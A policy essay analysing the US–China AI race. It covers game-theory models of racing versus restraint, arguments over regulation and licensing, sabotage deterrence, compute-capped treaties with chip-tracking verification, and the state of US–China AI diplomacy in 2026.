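Limited experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps but added to their risk of a setback. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They were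 more likely to choose it after their opponent had. They also tended to choose it more when behind, but that pattern was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and the behaviour of players with little at stake is weak evidence of how governments would act.

### Whether restraint can serve a country's own interest

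In some models, racing is the only rational choice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both race, although both would be better off if they took more care. But this formula has no term for catastrophe, so it can only count a pause as a loss.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) accounts for the risk of catastrophe, but that risk cancels out when each country decides whether to move first. A disaster would harm a country no matter who caused it, so fear of disaster is no reason to let a rival move first. This reasoning is sound only if one country's restraint doesn't change the overall chance of a disaster. If restraint gives researchers everywhere more time to make AI safe, the risk no longer cancels out.

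*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by allowing a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race. They assume that a state racing towards superintelligence runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that a state that pauses adds none. If a catastrophe is bad enough compared with the benefit of winning safely, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. If it is somewhat less bad, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

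They also find conditions in which the leader pauses and the follower races, the outcome critics of unilateral licensing fear. When the two are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough to pause, both race. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely.

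In most of the models so far, states or developers compete for a single prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies instead earn profits continuously and can change their pace of development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

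If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the simple strategies Fudenberg and Koh study. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk only pacing is. A leader that paces goes a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. It accepts a smaller lead because a disaster would be worse. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a government that expects the winner to dominate the world would have a much stronger reason to race than the companies they study.

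The two approaches also differ on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capability usually adds to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company can build a large lead before its rival can respond. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) helps explain the difference. Information can lead states to compete less if it shows they are far apart, or to cut safety sharply if it shows they are close. Public information is safer overall than private information unless a tiny lead in performance almost guarantees victory.

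### Abiri's case against giving up regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the case for sacrificing safety rules to win the AI race fails even on national security grounds. He says the case depends on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first increases security on balance.

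He cites figures from Stanford's AI Index against the first assumption. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a site where users compare chatbots. The gap on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. He also notes that the price of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold in two years, which makes it cheaper for rivals to catch up.

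These figures show that individual capabilities spread quickly, but they don't show that the American lead disappeared. Gaps in test scores shrink when both countries' models approach full marks, but measured in months, the United States has kept a lead throughout. A country can lose each advantage within a year and keep gaining new ones. Cheaper computing helps the leader as well as the countries behind it.

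Abiri's evidence against the second assumption mostly concerns well-designed rules, and much of it compares one approval process with another. Companies in a British financial regulator's "sandbox", where they could test products under supervision, got authorisation 40% faster than under its normal procedure, though they may have been unusually promising companies. He also cites the faster American drug reviews that followed the 1992 reform. Both examples are evidence that licensing can be made faster, but they don't show that companies move faster with a licensing requirement than without one. One survey he cites, in which 57% of institutional investors said clear rules would drive growth, was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies rather than AI.

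Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, but that most leading Chinese models cleared the approval process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. He accepts that bad regulation can do harm, so he and a critic of strict licensing could agree on many particular cases. His evidence refutes the claim that all safety rules sacrifice competitiveness, which is broader than the claim that strict licences do.

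Abiri is most persuasive on the third assumption. He argues that lightly regulated AI would soon help adversaries spread disinformation and hack, then help more people make biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that nobody controls. Recent evidence supports part of this, because American progress has helped some of the country's adversaries as well as its own companies. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic disclosed that people in China, Russia and Iran, among others, had misused its models. Five of the report's case studies involved work that could support biological weapons.

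But this kind of misuse is a reason for safeguards, not necessarily for a slow licence, and people can also misuse Chinese open-weight models. One of Abiri's examples, that the parameters of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, is also wrong. The news story he cites is about the 2023 leak of the original LLaMA, and Meta published Llama 3 openly.

### A short lead could still be decisive

Abiri concedes that sacrificing regulation might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Supporters of racing can accept nearly all his evidence about how quickly capabilities spread and reply that the lead doesn't need to last. If the first powerful system can improve itself, disable an enemy's weapons or take control of its networks, a few months might be enough. Abiri credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the related argument that early leads in AI may compound, while safety discoveries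 spread freely, even to those who are behind.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, which provides a partial test of how much a lead is worth. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. America had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to use them to force a settlement. A powerful AI could be different, because its owner could copy it in hours and use it secretly. But the government would still have to decide what to do with it, and an enemy with nuclear submarines could threaten retaliation if it realised what was happening.

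To turn a six-month lead into lasting dominance, the government would also have to trust an AI with enormous power after its developers had studied it for a few months at most. The more decisive the system is, the worse an error would be. This strengthens the case for keeping a lead, but also for using part of it for testing.

### Why rivals might sabotage the leader

A country close to dominance might also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expected states to sabotage the AI projects of a rival nearing dominance, first with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. They called this deterrent "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed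 because data centres are hard to protect. Fudenberg and Koh cite the idea as one way such threats might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, a lead is worth less than it seems, because rivals won't let the leader use it to dominate them. An attack that delayed American developers by a year would more than cancel a 6.5-month lead. Slower development would also give China less reason to attack. But a country far behind in hacking might be unable to carry out sabotage, so the United States has a reason to keep up even if they are right.

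The threat would probably not work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. Unlike a missile launch, a breakthrough inside a company may not be visible, particularly if it comes from better methods rather than a larger data centre. China might therefore attack too late or because of a false rumour. A developer could spread its work across many sites or keep copies of a model elsewhere. Bombing a data centre in Texas would also be an act of war against a nuclear power, and China's leaders might not risk it over a danger they couldn't confirm.

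### Weighing safety against speed

The last premise depends on how much a licence lowers the risk of disaster, how much it reduces the chance that an American developer comes first, and how bad a Chinese success would be. Nobody can measure these, but Armstrong and colleagues' measure of hostility can show how they relate to each other.

Take an invented race in which an American developer has an 80% chance of being first and a Chinese one 20%. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Count the harm of a catastrophe as 1 and the harm to the United States of a safe Chinese success as *e*. Without a licence, the expected harm is

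0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × (0.15 + 0.85e)

A licence lowers the American system's risk to *q* and the chance of an American finishing first to *P*. The expected harm becomes

P × q + (1 − P) × (0.15 + 0.85e)

The table gives the value of *P* at which the two are equal. The licence is worthwhile if the American chance of coming first stays above that value.

| Harm of a Chinese success | Risk falls from 15% to 12% | From 15% to 10% | From 15% to 5% |
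|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a catastrophe | 70% | 65% | 54% |
| Half of a catastrophe | 75% | 72% | 65% |
| As bad as a catastrophe | 77% | 76% | 72% |

A licence that cuts the risk of catastrophe by two thirds is worth a considerable loss of speed, even to someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be just as bad. If it adds little safety, it is worth only a small loss. Officials who focus on the race may reject even a licence that is worth the delay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

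A unilateral de facto ban does much worse. If American developers stop completely and China continues with the same 15% risk, *P* falls to zero and the expected harm rises for any *e* above zero. The ban could be worthwhile only if it made the Chinese system safer or stopped China from building it, for instance because Chinese developers had less to copy or both countries agreed to stop.

The value of *e* is a political judgement that differs between countries. An American official might put it close to 1, while someone in Brazil or Kenya might see little difference between American and Chinese dominance. The value also depends on whether any AI system will be decisive. If none is, and capabilities keep spreading within months, coming second does little harm and *e* is close to zero. Almost any licence that makes American systems safer is then worthwhile, however much it shortens the lead,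 provided that American developers still have some chance of coming first.

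## Licensing rules shared between countries

A country that requires licences loses much less of its lead if its rivals accept similar limits. Governments could secure such limits by certifying each other's rules, by making a strict licence conditional on a rival adopting one, or by signing a treaty that caps training.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify each country that had put them into law and could enforce them. It would inspect governments and leave companies to national regulators. This should partly reassure countries with leading laboratories, which worry that foreign inspectors would pass on their secrets.

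In one version of the plan, a certified country would have to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The model licence might apply to models trained with more than 10^24 operations, and the data centre licence to sites with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre that rented computing power to an unlicensed developer could lose its licence. At the rental price assumed earlier, 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million, so that threshold would now cover many developers. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it over time.

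Trade restrictions would pressure countries to join. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and would refuse to sell them advanced chips. A government that punishes a violator normally loses some trade, so each would rather leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own certificate. They accept that countries would find this arrangement harder to agree on, and that it could collapse if a country with a large market left.

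Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. If a country falls short of the agency's standards, the US aviation regulator can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force checks whether countries' rules against money laundering work in practice, and publicly lists countries with weak rules.

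AI would be harder to police at a border than airliners, because anyone can download a model, while an airliner has to land where officials can see it. Taken literally, the import ban would even cover a kettle that a Chinese factory had designed with an uncertified model, and customs officers could not tell how the kettle was designed. In practice, governments would probably enforce the ban only against AI services and chips.

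The plan also leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a project into the military. Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power.

MacCarthy proposes certifying models instead of countries. A neutral technical body would set tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would apply them to every model, including Chinese open-weight ones. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. It would have to concede less than if countries were certified, because no foreign body would judge its laws. But the licence would cover only the release of a model, so developers could still use unlicensed models internally.

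### Licences that tighten when a rival's do

A country can also write reciprocity into its own law. Congress could require a mild licence now and a strict one that would take effect only after an official certified that China had adopted an equivalent limit. The strict licence would lapse if China dropped its limit.

Governments have made other restrictions depend on what other countries do. In 1992 Congress banned American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, which lifted the ban, but the United States did not resume testing in response. The European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. It never adopted the higher target because its governments never agreed that the condition had been met.

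Deciding what counts as comparable would be at least as hard for AI, since the same limit can affect two countries differently. Suppose both banned training above 10^26 operations. American developers passed that level in 2025, while the largest Chinese runs known by this October had used about a fifth of it. The cap would shrink the American lead, because it would hold back American developers at once and leave Chinese ones room to grow fivefold. A limit on growth, such as letting each developer double its training computation once a year, would avoid this problem, but it would preserve the American lead, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. Each government therefore has a reason to reject the formula that the other prefers.

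The law would also have to allow for slow detection. If both countries agree to develop AI at half speed and China secretly continues at full speed, China gains half a month on the United States every month. If the United States takes six months to notice, it loses three months of its lead. If both had agreed to stop completely, it would lose six months, almost all of a 6.5-month lead. An agreement to slow down can therefore withstand poor monitoring much better than an agreement to stop.

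### Treaties that cap training

A treaty would settle the limits in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for agreements on AI or for ways to verify them. Four set a cap on the computation used to train a model:

| Proposal | Training banned above | Lighter rules above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 (monitoring) |
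| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) |

The two lower caps would ban training runs as large as China's biggest so far, which would halt frontier development in both countries. The two higher caps would allow a licensed industry.

Miotti and Aguirre would also limit how fast computing systems may run, which matters as much as the cap on total operations. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations a second, a training run of 10^27 operations would take about four months. At Miotti's limit of 10^19, it would take more than three years, by which time the model would be obsolete. Miotti's effective cap for a commercial developer is therefore well below 10^27.

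### Finding the chips

Inspectors can enforce a cap only if they know where large training runs could happen. New chips are the easiest to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that advanced chips depend on few suppliers. ASML makes chipmaking machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and check that it arrived at a monitored data centre.

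Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras inside the data centre and measure its power use and network traffic. Developers would report their large training runs, and inspectors could rerun parts of them to see whether they gave the same results. If inspectors still had doubts, they could shut the site down.

None of this would reveal computing done on chips that inspectors didn't know about. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

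Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs more cooling equipment than is normal for a building of its size. One analysis of satellite images identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but none of the four below. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Intelligence agencies can probably detect more than this public research did, but a government can also take steps to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out.

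How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, the time needed to reach the cap is:

| Cap | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

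A cap of 10^27 FLOP on training compute is fairly easy to enforce, because anyone breaking it would need a site so large that it would be hard to hide. Breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP could take only 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building. A treaty would have to lower its cap as training methods improved, which would move the cap towards levels at which detection fails.

Chip counts can also miss hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, not the gaming cards that Chinese firms buy in bulk. China also makes some AI chips of its own, which inspectors could count only with Beijing's permission.

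### When cheating pays

Suppose a government gains *G* if it breaks the treaty without being caught and loses *P* if others catch it in time, and the chance of being caught is *d*. Cheating pays if

(1 − d) × G > d × P, or d < G / (G + P)

If the gain from a violation is twice the penalty, inspectors need to catch more than two thirds of violations to deter them, but if the penalty is three times the gain, catching one in four is enough.

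The gain from cheating would be unusually large under an AI treaty that otherwise worked. If every other country stopped at the cap, a country that secretly trained a model ten times as large would get a lead that no other country could quickly match. The Soviet Union faced a similar temptation after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet government built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

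Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify how countries should respond to a violation. The most obvious penalty for China would be losing access to foreign chips, but that will hurt less as Huawei makes more of its own, and other governments would have to be willing to impose it.

A steady 10-megawatt load could come from a hidden AI data centre, a bitcoin mine or a chemical plant, so it doesn't prove that a country is cheating. Several of the eight proposals therefore give inspectors the right to visit a suspicious site at short notice. A government might refuse such a visit because it was cheating, or because the site held military secrets unrelated to AI.

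### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of the AI agreements that the United States and China announced in 2026 limits what a company may train or release. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

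In September, they agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that the announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would disclose. Before their third meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said they would also use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

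At that meeting, on November 19, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is the closest they have come to a shared restriction, but it covers how armies use AI, not how companies develop it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

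Chinese leaders speak more warmly than Trump about controlling AI. In September, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep the technology "under human control" (Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*), and he made the same point in Shenzhen. But these remarks don't offer to limit Chinese developers, and ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping* reports that both presidents have resisted calls to slow AI development. A government that is behind in AI also has an interest in international rules that might restrain the country ahead. China's actions are mixed evidence of whether it would limit its developers. In July, MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, but its draft export rules in October left developers a way to publish new ones.

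Trump has been blunter, telling the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Later that week he agreed to the incident channel with Xi, so he evidently objects more to international supervision than to dealing with Beijing. A reciprocal arrangement between the two countries is therefore possible in principle. But it would require limits on American companies, and Trump also told the UN that his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

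Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing on October 7, "like the Soviet era red phone", MeriTalk reports. It would be used for incidents or failures of control that could threaten either country or international security. Her framework would also have independent experts audit the most dangerous models before release and have the United States work with allies on common standards. Democrats are about to take over the Senate, so she could chair the committee next year.

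A hotline could make a later agreement safer, though it would not slow any country's AI development. If American satellites spotted what looked like a forbidden data centre, Washington could ask about it before lifting its own limits. Shared testing methods would also help, because two countries cannot match their release licences until they agree on which test results count as dangerous.

### If the chip-making countries agree and China does not

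The countries that control the chip supply could adopt a common licence without waiting for China. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would be the essential members. Japan also supplies important chipmaking equipment and materials.

Many governments already want common rules. Twenty-two leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on September 21. The non-binding statement calls for compulsory testing before deployment and for UN members to consider a new body to set and verify standards. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Without the United States, the other governments could set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, but they could not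 license training in the United States, where most of it happens.

If the United States did join, a shared licence would largely solve the problem of developers moving abroad. A company could not escape by moving from California to Seoul, and it would find few advanced chips outside the group. The members would also form a larger market. In the earlier example, a company that made half its sales in the United States would gain by leaving if it had to wait more than six months for a licence. If the members together accounted for 80% of its sales and barred unlicensed models, the limit would be

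6 × log₂(1 / (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 14 months

The agreement would do less about Chinese competition, since it could slow China only by withholding chips and models. If tighter controls halved a leading Chinese laboratory's computing power, the square-root rule described earlier would cut its pace from the 53% of the full American pace that Parrack's figures imply to

0.53 × √0.5 ≈ 37%

Members that developed AI at half speed would then keep their lead. If they stopped completely, a lead of 6.5 months would last about 17 months instead of 12. These figures are optimistic, because a laboratory that can still copy American models advances faster than its own research would allow.

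The United States is already tightening its chip controls without any such agreement. Under a rule announced on November 16, exporters need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies cannot rent them there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Singapore's prime minister had signed the call for common standards less than two months earlier. An alliance would have to offer such countries something better than being treated as a way around chip controls.

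The controls also weaken China's incentive to join later. Trager and colleagues accept that certification alone would probably not entitle a country to advanced chips, because governments also restrict them for strategic reasons. China has little reason to admit inspectors if it would still be refused the chips. In September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the best chips "crown jewels" and said they were not part of the talks with Beijing.

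An offer of chips for use only in inspected data centres would give China a stronger reason to accept limits. But China could take the chips, expel the inspectors and use the extra computing power to catch up. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would partly guard against this by using chips that need a digital licence to keep running. If the inspectors had to leave, the supplier could stop renewing the licences, which would shut down the chips unless Chinese engineers had found a way to disable the lock.
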